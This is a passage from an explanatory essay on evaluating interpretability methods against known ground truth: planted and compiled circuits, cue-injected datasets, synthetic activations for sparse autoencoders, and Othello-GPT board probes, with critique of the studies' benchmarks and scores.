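Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the number of simultaneous changes, which can push activations outside their normal range in any network. But the training may also be at fault. Strict training swapped one spare component at a time, so it did little to stop spare components from compensating for one another or many small contributions from adding up. Anders and Garriga-Alonso suspected the first problem. In their version, each spare component has a 50% chance of being swapped at every step, so several usually change together.

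They also reviewed the benchmark's tasks, and found that some didn't work as intended and others were "pure memorization". Deciding whether a word has an odd number of letters, for example, takes only a lookup table. All five tasks they considered most robust have spare components with some effect under zero ablation, compared with only three of the other eleven, so the circuits that look cleanest are mostly in the simplest tasks.

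### How natural the networks are

Besides comparing weights, Gupta and colleagues tested whether planted networks respond to analysis as ordinary ones do. They ran ACDC, the method that discards connections one by one, at many thresholds. At each threshold, they ablated the components ACDC had rejected and measured the remaining accuracy. Over five tasks, the correlation with the accuracies of ordinary networks was 0.80 for planted networks, 0.57 for compiled ones, and 0.86 for networks trained without the strictness loss. Using that loss to close off side routes may therefore make a network slightly less natural, although they consider the difference too small to support a claim.

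A comparison with an actual language model is much less favourable. In GPT-2 small, swapping a component of the published IOI circuit changed the output 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it (leaving out the first MLP, which the original study of the circuit didn't examine). In the planted IOI network, the median circuit component changed the output 99% of the time, and the spare components almost never did. Gupta and colleagues use the GPT-2 figures to argue that hand-found circuits make poor ground truth, since some components outside the circuit matter more than some inside it. The planted circuit is also much easier to identify, because GPT-2 small seems to spread the computation over many components that each matter a little.

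### The ranking of methods

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 main models: ACDC, two versions of subnetwork probing (one that selects components and one that selects connections), edge attribution patching (EAP), and EAP with integrated gradients. EAP estimates the effect of a swap without performing it for each connection. It multiplies the change in the activation by the gradient, which is the slope of the output measure at the current activation. EAP with integrated gradients instead averages the slope over several points between the old value and the new one.

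ACDC had clearly higher AUROC than component-level subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from that method about 74% of the time, compared with 91% for plain EAP and only 54% for connection-level subnetwork probing. ACDC did not differ significantly from EAP with integrated gradients (p ≈ 0.10). Gupta and colleagues conclude that the two are equally good, but a non-significant difference on 16 networks is not enough to establish that.

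The large gap between ACDC and component-level subnetwork probing may come partly from how they were scored. The benchmark scores connections, but the component-level method selects only components, so the researchers counted every connection between two selected components as selected, including connections that the network doesn't use. The version of subnetwork probing that selects connections directly came much closer to ACDC.

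Small gradients are a more serious concern. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the networks, and suggest that training to 100% on both kinds of swap may have caused them. This could explain the weak results of plain EAP and subnetwork probing, which both rely on gradients. Suppose an activation of 1 means "spam" and 0 means "not spam", and the network's answer flips abruptly at 0.5. Changing the activation from 1 to 0 reverses the answer, but the slope at 1 is almost zero, so EAP estimates almost no effect. ACDC detects the reversal because it actually makes the change. EAP with integrated gradients also does well, because some of the points where it measures the slope lie near 0.5.

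The test used to certify the key may also favour ACDC. Under strict training, a component is part of the circuit if swapping in its activation from another input changes the output, and ACDC searches for connections by almost the same test. This circularity is mild, because the researchers chose the program and the positions of its parts beforehand, without any influence from ACDC. But a method based on zero ablation would report the spare components that supply constants, and scoring against the key would count them as errors.

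Gupta and colleagues accept that their networks are tiny and perform one task each. They call the benchmark a "worst-case analysis" because, they argue, a method that can't find the right circuit here won't give faithful results in a large language model. This follows only if planted networks are easier to analyse in every way that matters. That is plausible for ACDC, so a poor score would have been strong evidence against it. For plain EAP, the flat gradients may make these networks harder to analyse than ordinary ones, so its poor score is weak evidence of how it would perform on other networks.

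*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, which avoids both problems because it uses neither swaps nor gradients. It records activations and uses sparse linear regression to predict those of later components from those of earlier ones. On the same 16 models and an IOI task, its circuits were about as close to the keys as those of EAP and EAP with integrated gradients, and it took much less computing time. The comparison did not include ACDC, so it can't show whether the key favours methods that use swaps. It also measured closeness by counting the connections on which two circuits differ and, as with plain accuracy, a method can improve its score on that measure by leaving connections out.

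### Adding more models

After the evaluation, Gupta and colleagues added 69 models to the original 17, using the revised sampling from Anders and Garriga-Alonso. Most of these models score just under 100% on the swap checks, and the lowest scores 99.6%.

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, needed still more solved examples because they wanted to train a graph neural network, a type of network that takes graphs as input, to predict circuits. They took 30 further candidates from TracrBench, compiled each program, planted its circuit by strict training, reloaded the saved network, and checked on new inputs whether it still behaved like the program. Of the 30, 21 failed this check and one did not compile within the time limit, which left eight.

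Discarding the failures was right, since a network that can't do the task doesn't contain a working circuit for it. But the benchmark therefore covers only circuits that training can fit into the places assigned to them. At least five of the eight remaining networks have circuits with three connections or fewer. If the failed programs were mostly larger, the scores overstate how well methods do on circuits in general. This would matter less if circuits that train easily were also the ones most likely to arise in ordinary networks, but nobody has shown that they are.

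The failures may also come more from the training than from the programs. Gupta and colleagues set the weight of the strictness loss from 0.4 to 10 depending on the task, and for some tasks the results varied considerably with the random starting weights. Since InterpBench already contained 59 of TracrBench's 121 programs, the rest may have been harder than average. A success rate of 8 in 30 is therefore a poor estimate of how often planting a circuit works, but it is low enough that builders of such benchmarks should report what they discarded.

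InterpBench is also less varied than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues removed 48 of its models because they had the same circuits as eight others, and one more because the released network was defective. Many of the later tasks each apply one function, such as sine or square root, to every number in a list, so they test a circuit-finding method in nearly the same way.

Tan and colleagues reran the five original methods on 16 models, 15 of them from InterpBench. Across all available thresholds, the median AUROC was 0.979 for ACDC, 0.975 for EAP with integrated gradients, 0.960 for plain EAP, and about 0.85 for both versions of subnetwork probing. When they compared circuits at ten fixed sizes, EAP with integrated gradients came first. Plain EAP had been the worst method in the original evaluation, but here it scored far above subnetwork probing across all thresholds. The models and settings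 differ, so this doesn't prove that flat gradients caused EAP's original low ranking, but that ranking evidently doesn't hold even for planted circuits in general.

A method with a high AUROC could also still make many errors. The median circuit contained only 5.7% of the network's connections. When Tan and colleagues allowed each method no more connections than the answer key has, ACDC had a median precision of 0.708 and a median recall of 0.562, so it typically missed more than two fifths of the circuit.

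Tan and colleagues' own graph network reached a median AUROC of 0.946 at the ten fixed sizes. They trained it on planted circuits, so it could have learned to detect traces of strict training, such as unusually inactive spare heads, rather than features that mark circuits in ordinary networks. Testing on unseen programs can't rule this out, because strict training also produced the networks for those programs. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to networks of this kind.

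### Several circuits in one network

Each InterpBench network performs a single task, so it has too few features for a useful test of sparse autoencoders. Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to fix this by planting several circuits in the same network. They designed circuits by hand for four tasks: checking whether brackets balance, checking whether there are more opening than closing brackets, removing adjacent duplicates from a list, and removing every item that has already appeared. They first planted each circuit alone, to confirm that a transformer could learn it, and then trained networks to contain several. A token at the start of the input specifies the task, and one attention head is assigned to read it.

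The circuits use separate attention heads but share MLPs. Anders and Garriga-Alonso hoped the shared MLPs would develop polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. They could have forced this by assigning several variables to the same neurons, but they wanted it to arise from training. They ran out of time before checking whether it had.

Their work also shows that a network can easily pass interchange checks without being properly tested. Nearly all random strings of brackets are unbalanced, so a network that always answers "unbalanced" is right about 99% of the time. Swaps between random strings rarely change the correct answer, so the same network would also pass almost all interchange checks that use them. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore built a dataset with many balanced strings, plus strings that fail for different reasons. A score of 100% on interchange checks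 is impressive only if many of the swaps should have changed the output.

Combining tasks creates cases with no correct output. If a swap changes the task token, the bracket checker may receive the letter "c", which is not a valid input for it. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced such tokens with random valid ones. That makes training possible, but the "right" answer after such a swap is then partly a convention.

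Gupta and colleagues call testing a sparse autoencoder on these networks a "chicken-and-egg" problem. If it doesn't find the expected features, either the autoencoder is poor or the training didn't create those features. The answer key can't be used to tell which, because strict training fixes what a whole MLP contributes to the output but not how its neurons represent it. The depth of nested brackets, for example, might lie along one direction or be spread over several. Gupta and colleagues suggest aligning variables with particular subspaces, meaning chosen sets of directions within a component. This would give researchers an answer key for features as well as circuits, but they would have to decide in advance what form the features take, which is part of what they use sparse autoencoders to find out.

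## Constructing data so that only one explanation should be right

Researchers can also design the data a network learns from instead of altering the network. Suppose they write training data in which every positive film review contains the word "excellent", every negative one contains "terrible", and no other word is related to the label. A network that labels these reviews correctly has to rely on those two words. A method that attributes one of the network's predictions to the word "actors" is wrong.

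Constructing the data avoids some of the problems with compiled and planted circuits. The network learns by ordinary training, so its weights are not unusually tidy, and no extra loss forces the computation into assigned places. Because researchers know every cue in the data, they can also change one property at a time, such as the length of a cue, and find out which change makes a method fail. However, the ground truth describes the data, and a network may use the data differently from how the designers expected.

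### Planted cues

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ran this test on sentences from film reviews. They replaced every label with the result of a coin toss, so that the original words no longer predicted the label, and then added cues that did. Short additions were single words, such as "awful" or "brilliant", at the beginning or end. Long additions were whole sentences, such as "A total waste of time." or "I like this movie." Replacements were subtler. For example, "a", "an" and "the" all became "a" if the label was negative and "the" if it was positive, and every punctuation mark became a full stop or a comma depending on the label. The replacements changed 27% of the words on average. Each type of cue also had a version in which only the positive reviews received it.

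They compared six methods that rank the words of an input by importance. One uses the gradient at the input, and another averages gradients along a path. LIME fits a linear model to the network's predictions on altered copies of the input, SHAP estimates Shapley values, and occlusion removes one word at a time. Zhou and Shah's own method searches for a ranking whose top words change the prediction most when removed and preserve it best when kept. The table gives each method's precision over its top k words, where k is the number of words in the key.

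| Method | Short, both labels | Short, positive only | Long, both labels | Long, positive only | Replacement, both labels | Replacement, positive only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
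| Occlusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ranking search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Random order | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Occlusion does as well as any other method on short additions but is the worst of the six on replacements, so testing only short additions would be misleading. It probably does badly on replacements because the cues are redundant. Removing one at a time changes little while others still support the same prediction, as with ACDC and the OR gate.

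The ranking search comes first on long additions when only positive reviews have them, and fourth when both labels do. Zhou and Shah attribute this to how the search works. When only positive reviews have an added sentence, removing it makes the review look exactly like a negative one. When both labels have one, removing "I like this movie" isn't enough, because a negative review would need a sentence like "A total waste of time". The method does best on the cue that resembles its own procedure, so the choice of cue strongly affects which method ranks first.

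The key itself may also partly explain the lower scores. A network can tell "A total waste of time" from "I like this movie" by the word "waste" alone. If it does, a faithful method would rank "waste" first but would not favor "of" over the rest of the review, whereas the key includes the whole sentence. One SHAP result is consistent with this. On long additions to positive reviews, the added word that SHAP ranked lowest was on average 98% of the way down its list, compared with 88% in a random order. SHAP may be bad at this task, or the network may treat some of the added words as irrelevant or even as evidence against the label.

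Planted cues have an advantage over scores based on removing words, because a method can't optimise directly for cues when it has no access to the key. The ranking search shows that a method can optimise directly for a word-removal score, since computing the score takes only the network and the input. But as Zhou and Shah acknowledge, tests with planted cues cover only mechanisms that researchers can induce. Making a network depend on the word "awful" is much easier than making it weigh sarcasm against a plot summary in a known way.

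### Networks that don't use the evidence

Researchers who explain graph neural networks ran into this problem early. They often plant a motif, a small pattern of connected nodes, in a larger graph and make the label depend on it. They then expect a good explanation to highlight the motif. Faber and colleagues (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argued that the network may solve the task without the motif, or with only part of it.

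*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the pitfalls they found. Suppose half the graphs contain a ring and the other half a star. A network can look only for stars and answer "ring" by default, so a key that lists the ring is wrong for half the graphs. A network may also need only part of a motif, like the word "waste" in the added sentence. A network that performs poorly may not have learned the rule, so a method that fails to find the motif may be correct. An explanation can also match the key for a trivial reason, such as when a method always names a node's nearest neighbours and these happen to cover the motif.

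The default-answer problem could have affected the film reviews too, since a network could detect the five positive words and classify everything else as negative. The perfect scores on short additions suggest that it used the negative words as well. If it had ignored them, LIME and occlusion could not have found them in negative reviews, because neither method uses the key. When several methods match a key they don't use, the match supports both the key and the methods. Low scores are harder to interpret, because either the key or the methods could be wrong.

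Faber and colleagues still supported using synthetic data. They thought the usual alternative, deleting parts of a real graph and measuring how the output changes, was worse, and built three benchmarks meant to avoid the pitfalls of synthetic data. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) later introduced a generator for the same purpose. It also reports that, for some existing benchmarks, picking nodes or edges at random is enough to recover the correct explanation.

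A dataset can have more than one correct rule. Three of four graph datasets commonly used for such tests have a second rule that also fits the labels, and some network designs tend to learn that one.

*GInX-Eval* (2023) checks a key by removing edges from the graphs, retraining the network on what is left, and measuring how much accuracy it loses. The planted edges were crucial for correct predictions, while the edges outside the key were uninformative. This is useful, but it mostly describes the data, because a retrained network may come to depend on edges that the original network ignored. A more direct check would replace "excellent" with "terrible" and see whether the original network's answer changes. But occlusion does nearly the same thing, so using this check to decide which words belong in the key would make the key circular.

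### Generating activations instead of inputs

Researchers can avoid the question of what a network does with its data by leaving the network out. To test sparse autoencoders, they write down a list of features, generate activations from it, and train the SAE on those. The generator is usually some version of this equation:

```
a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + ... + c_N d_N + b
```

Here a is the activation, each d is the direction of one feature, each c is the amount of that feature present, and b is a constant. Most of the amounts are zero in any one sample. The SAE receives only a and has to find the directions.

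A single activation can have two equally short explanations. Suppose there are two dimensions and three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it makes directions overlap. If the first feature has amount 2 and the third has amount 5, the activation is (2 + 3, 0 + 4), or (5, 4). But 5 of the first and 4 of the second also give (5, 4), again using two features. We can't tell from this sample alone which explanation is right, so the SAE has to find directions that give short explanations across millions of samples.

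The generator records which features it used, so researchers can measure recovery directly. In a real language model, nobody could tell which of the two explanations is right. The usual measure is the cosine similarity between each true direction and the nearest direction in the SAE's dictionary. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) pairs features and dictionary entries one to one before averaging the similarities, so that one entry can't get credit for two features. It also treats each entry as a detector for its best-matching feature and computes F1, which shows whether the entry is active on the right samples.

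Earlier synthetic tests often had fewer than ten independent features. The standard version of SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. Some features are common and most are rare, as with words in a language. About two thirds of the features form a hierarchy, in which a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and sibling features like "dog" and "bird" cannot be active together. Weak correlations also make some features more likely to occur together. The SAEs have only 4,096 entries, on the assumption that SAEs for real language models also have fewer entries than the model has features.

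Matryoshka SAEs, which have to reconstruct the input using only the first part of the dictionary as well as all of it, had the best feature recovery and the highest F1, about 0.88, but they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but scored poorly on recovery and F1.

An ordinary SAE decides in one step which entries are active. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks the entry that fits the activation best, subtracts its contribution, then picks the entry that best fits the remainder. Part of the remainder comes from features that have no entry, since 4,096 entries can't cover 16,384 features. By chance, some unrelated entry will point partly in the same direction as the remainder. If their cosine similarity is 0.15, adding that entry removes 0.15², or about 2%, of the remaining squared error, even though its feature isn't present. With a similarity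 of 0.3, it removes 9%.

More overlap therefore rewards wrong choices more. To test this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the features the same. With fewer dimensions, and so more overlap, Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations better, but its recovery and F1 got worse. The other designs reconstructed the activations less well. This experiment is the best argument for synthetic activations, because nobody can vary superposition in a finished language model and compare the result with a complete list of features.

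*Stop Probing, Start Coding* is more favourable to encoders that process each sample in several steps. It finds that they can recover hidden factors under superposition, while the fixed encoder of an ordinary SAE systematically falls short. The two findings may be compatible, because working out which entries are active is a different problem from learning what the entries should be.

Probes trained on the same activations with the correct labels reached an average F1 of 0.974. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this to argue that the information was available and the SAEs failed to extract it. They are right, but the gap between 0.88 and 0.974 probably overstates the failure, because each probe had its own cut-off, chosen to maximise F1, while an SAE entry counted as active whenever its value was above zero. The probes also covered the 4,096 most frequent features, which are not necessarily the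 ones the SAEs learned.

### Explaining the variance without finding the features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a simpler generator, with independent features and no hierarchy, and got a more dramatic failure. They placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, activated an average of 20 per sample, and gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and number of active entries.

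When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none of them, even though they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which most people would take as a sign of reasonable success. Counting any cosine similarity above 0.8 as a recovery, BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9%.

TopK and BatchTopK differ only slightly. TopK keeps a fixed number of entries for every sample, here 20, while BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 across a batch, so the number can vary between samples. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter rule leaves less room for wrong solutions. Whatever the reason, TopK's success shows that the features were recoverable, so the other designs did not fail because the task was impossible.

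In the other version, the most common features appeared in about 6 in 100 samples and the rarest in 3 in a million. All four designs explained around 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

These percentages count rare and common features equally. Under the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the times any feature is active, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. An SAE could therefore miss more than half the features and still capture nearly all the feature activity in a typical sample. This makes TopK's 43% look much better as a description of ordinary behaviour, but it is less reassuring for safety, where the feature of interest may almost never be active.

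Korznikov and colleagues say that a more realistic setting would only be harder, because real features are correlated, but real models also have many more dimensions, which makes the problem easier. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so 19 other active features together disturb the reading of one feature by about 0.1 × √19, or 44% of a typical feature's strength. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, the disturbance would be about 9%, or about 26% with 160 active features. The experiment shows that high explained variance doesn't guarantee recovery, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many features SAEs miss in real models.

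Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, and TopK again did best. Its average similarity to the true features was 0.64 with 20 active entries and 0.83 with 100. Matryoshka came last, with 0.31 and 0.38. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka the best of five designs on the same benchmark, but they did not test TopK. The two teams used different recovery measures and training settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had modified the Matryoshka training to reduce the number of entries that almost never become active. So even with exact ground truth, the finding that Matryoshka is best may hold only for one way of training it.

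### Random dictionaries on real activations

Because the correct features of a real language model are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores can at least distinguish a normally trained SAE from one that had little chance to learn features. They fixed parts of an SAE at or near random values and trained the rest. A frozen decoder has random directions, and a frozen encoder has random rules for when each entry is active. A soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must stay close to its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

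They trained these on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. For BatchTopK in Gemma's middle layer, they reported results on three measures. The interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict from a short description whether an entry is active. Probing tests how well the single best entry identifies a concept such as sentiment. Causal editing tests whether changing entries can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

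| Test | Fully trained | Best frozen version |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 (soft-frozen decoder) |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 (soft-frozen decoder) |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 (frozen decoder) |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 (soft-frozen decoder) |

These scores are alarmingly close, but Korznikov and colleagues' word "match" is too strong. The table shows the best frozen version for each test, and no single version did this well on all of them. Across both models, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, even with only three training runs each.

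The frozen versions are also less random than they sound. With a frozen decoder, the encoder still learns when each entry should be active, and probing uses only that. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction can't come close to an arbitrary feature. But a direction with similarity 0.8 to its starting direction can still have similarity 0.6 to some direction at right angles to the starting one, which leaves considerable room for learning. They tightened the limit to 0.95, which reduces that second similarity to at most about 0.31. The probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so this room for learning can't explain most of the result.

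The frozen encoder is the harder test because it fixes which inputs activate an entry, apart from a threshold. It scored 0.64 on both probing and causal editing, and only about 30% of its entries had an interpretability score above 0.7. Trained SAEs evidently learn something that random ones lack, but it raises their scores very little.

Frozen versions of TopK also did nearly as well as the trained one on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success on their synthetic data was an artefact of the simplified setup. This doesn't follow, because if they are right that the scores can't show whether an SAE has found the true features, the scores can't show that TopK has failed to find them either. TopK's advantage on SynthSAEBench is also evidence that its success was not limited to one generator.

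### When the generator shares the SAE's assumption

The features in synthetic activations are known exactly because a generator builds each activation by adding up a few directions from a large list. This assumes that networks represent information in the same format that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are designed to find. Real models may use another format, for example one in which features occupy curved surfaces instead of single directions. If so, the benchmark rewards SAEs for an assumption that is true of the synthetic data but not of real models.

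Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that this makes the benchmark a lower bound. An SAE that fails when its main assumption holds exactly is unlikely to work when the assumption holds only roughly. This is a good reason to take failures seriously, even if the data are not realistic in every way. Success on the benchmark is much weaker evidence, because the design that benefits most from exact linear structure might also degrade most without it.

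The argument also doesn't show where the problem with real SAEs lies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the assumption about linear directions. Their results show that SAEs have trouble even when the assumption is true, but on a real model both the SAEs and the assumption could be at fault.

Their stronger reply is that the benchmark reproduces five patterns researchers have already seen with real language models. Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of feature quality despite poor reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on those tests. Trained probes beat SAEs. BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally. Allowing more active entries raises recall and lowers precision. If the synthetic data had nothing in common with real activations, all five patterns would be unlikely to reappear.

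Some of these agreements are more informative than others. More active entries would tend to raise recall and lower precision on almost any data, and trained probes have the advantage of seeing the labels. The reversal between Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit is much harder to predict, so it is stronger evidence. But it also persisted when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the strength of the correlations, the depth of the hierarchy and the frequency of the features, so the finding is robust, but reproducing it gives little evidence that any particular setting is right. They say they don't know how to choose these settings, because nobody knows the true features of a language model.

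The comparison also relies on the scores that researchers use for real SAEs. Matryoshka's reputation comes partly from tests like single-entry probing, where a random decoder does almost as well as a trained one. If both benchmarks rank the designs in the same order, they may both be measuring feature recovery, or Matryoshka may have some other property that raises both scores. The agreement is decent evidence that synthetic activations can reveal faults that matter in practice, but it can't confirm that language model activations are sparse sums of directions, since the generator was never tested against an alternative. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose building generators on rival assumptions and checking which ones produce SAEs that behave like those trained on real models, which would be a much better test.

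### A testbed that tested something else

Even the designers of a task can be wrong about what a network learns from it. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, one per input. For each input x, the correct output was x + ReLU(x), where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. They built the network to test methods that split a network's weights into separate mechanisms.

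With 50 neurons, the obvious strategy is to compute ReLU for 50 of the 100 inputs and ignore it for the rest. That gives an average squared error of about 0.083 for each active input. The trained network reached about 0.06 and seemed to treat all 100 inputs alike. The natural explanation was that it computed all 100 ReLUs by sharing neurons among them, which researchers call computation in superposition. If so, a method tested on this network would have to find 100 mechanisms in 50 neurons.

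*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) traces the advantage to a side effect of the design. A fixed random matrix W spreads the 100 inputs over 1,000 dimensions, and its transpose Wᵀ reads off the outputs. The random directions overlap slightly, so a little of each input leaks into the outputs for the others through a connection that bypasses the neurons. The neurons have to make up for this, which changes their task from ReLU(x) to

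```
ReLU(x) + Mx,   where M = I − WWᵀ
```

The matrix M, which looks like a nuisance, was the source of the low error. Without it, the network did no better than the obvious strategy. As M grew from zero, the error at first fell almost linearly, and replacing M with random numbers gave similar results. When a network trained with M was then trained further without it, the error immediately rose to the level of the obvious strategy or above it. The neurons' directions also lay mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace most closely tied to M.

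The mechanism is not fully understood, which is why the title includes "probably". But the experiments rule out the original answer key. A method that correctly found neurons devoted to M would have scored lower for not finding 100 shared ReLU functions.

Researchers have since produced a version that does seem to share neurons as intended. Removing the leak was not enough, because training on squared error still produced a network that computed half the functions and ignored the rest. Training on the fourth power of the error penalizes large mistakes much more heavily, and the network then handles all 100 inputs about equally well. Each input activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and the output weights approximately reverse this code. Researchers had to learn this by studying the trained network, because the task doesn't specify which neurons to combine. A simplified network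 with the same combinations and three adjustable numbers has a loss 13% higher than the trained one, so this description captures most of the mechanism but not everything the network learned.

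## Using game positions as labels for what a network represents

Board games provide exact labels for networks that nobody has altered to make labeling possible. The moves of a game of chess or Othello determine the position, so a short program can replay millions of games and list the contents of every square after every move with little computation. People can't reasonably disagree about whether there is a disc on D5. The network learns by ordinary training on lists of moves and never receives the board or has to produce it. If researchers find the board in its activations, they have therefore found an intermediate result that nobody put there. Compiled and planted circuits can't provide such a result, and neither can film reviews with added cues, where the known answers cover only the input.

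### Othello-GPT and its two codings

The best-known case is Othello-GPT, introduced by Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) in *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs flip to the player's colour. Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, with one token for each playable square. Its top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that begin with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

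They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which scores each label with a weighted sum of the activations, was wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer of the network. A probe with one extra layer, which can combine activations nonlinearly, was wrong on 1.7% of squares at the network's best layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a linear form.

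*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by its colour. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with about 75% for colours.

A single move shows how the codings differ. At the start, D4 and E5 hold black discs, D5 and E4 hold white ones, and it is black's turn. Black plays C5, which traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and flips it to black. It is then white's turn.

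| Square | Colour before | Colour after | Relative label before | Relative label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | empty | black | empty | yours |
| D4 | black | black | mine | yours |
| D5 | white | black | yours | yours |
| E4 | white | white | yours | mine |
| E5 | black | black | mine | yours |

In the relative coding, the three discs that nobody touched all change their labels, and the one that flipped keeps its label.

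To get from one coding to the other, a probe has to know whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then

```
colour = m × t     (1 is black, −1 is white)
```

A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them. Suppose it scores "black" as am + bt + c. The scores for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, and so do the scores for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). So no choice of weights can make both black scores positive and both white scores negative. A probe with an extra layer can multiply m and t, which is the nonlinear step needed to translate them into colours, so its success was compatible with a linear representation.

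The 75% is close to what a probe would get without any information about colour. In an average position, about 46% of squares are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right on that 46% plus half of the other 54%, or 73% of squares.

The relative coding suits the task because the rule for legal moves depends only on which discs belong to the player about to move. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) make this point in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* and report almost the same accuracies for a network they trained themselves. Both teams also found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves.

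Nanda and colleagues edited the network's activations to confirm that it uses these directions. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", they added the "mine" direction for that square, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it. But the earlier, nonlinear method used by Li and colleagues had already achieved 0.12. Its success gave them good reason to believe that the network represented the board, but did not show them that their labels were awkward.

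The positions were correct in both studies, and only the coding changed. The better coding still mislabels some positions, because a player with no legal move has to pass and the list of moves doesn't show it. Nanda and colleagues treated black as "mine" on odd-numbered moves and white as "mine" on even-numbered ones. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) point out in *From States to Dynamics* that this rule fails after a pass, and they replay the game to work out whose turn it is. Without the replay, a single pass gives every disc the wrong relative label until somebody passes again. Such positions must be rare, or the probes could not have exceeded 99%.

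### Floor and headroom

Some of an Othello board can be predicted from the moves without working out any flips. A corner disc, for example, can never flip, so it keeps the colour of the player who placed it. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) therefore compares every probe score with two reference points. The floor is the accuracy a predictor reaches from a stated set of simple facts about the input, without using the network. The ceiling is the best accuracy possible from the full input, which for Othello is exactly 1. The headroom is the gap between them.

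```
share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)
```

For Othello, Garg's fullest set of facts covers whether anyone has played on a square, which player did, and how long ago. This amounts to what the board would look like if discs never flipped. Predictors trained on these facts were right on 80% of squares.

| Labels | Probe | Floor | Probe accuracy | Share of headroom |
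|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.89 | 45% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |

The linear colour probe is less accurate than a list of who played where. With different labels, a linear probe on the same network recovers 92% of the headroom, so the colour probe's low score doesn't show that the network fails to track flips. A score below the floor can result from a bad choice of labels as easily as from a lack of information in the network.

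The floor also depends on which facts the predictor is given and on the type of predictor. When Garg allowed only the move number and the location of the square, the floor dropped to 0.62, and the linear colour probe recovered 33% of the headroom. A floor that included a rough guess at the flips would be higher than 0.80. Garg recommends choosing the facts before looking at the probe scores, and reporting several floors when no single one is obviously right. The 0.80 floor came from a nonlinear predictor, while a linear one reached only 0.76, barely above the linear colour probe.

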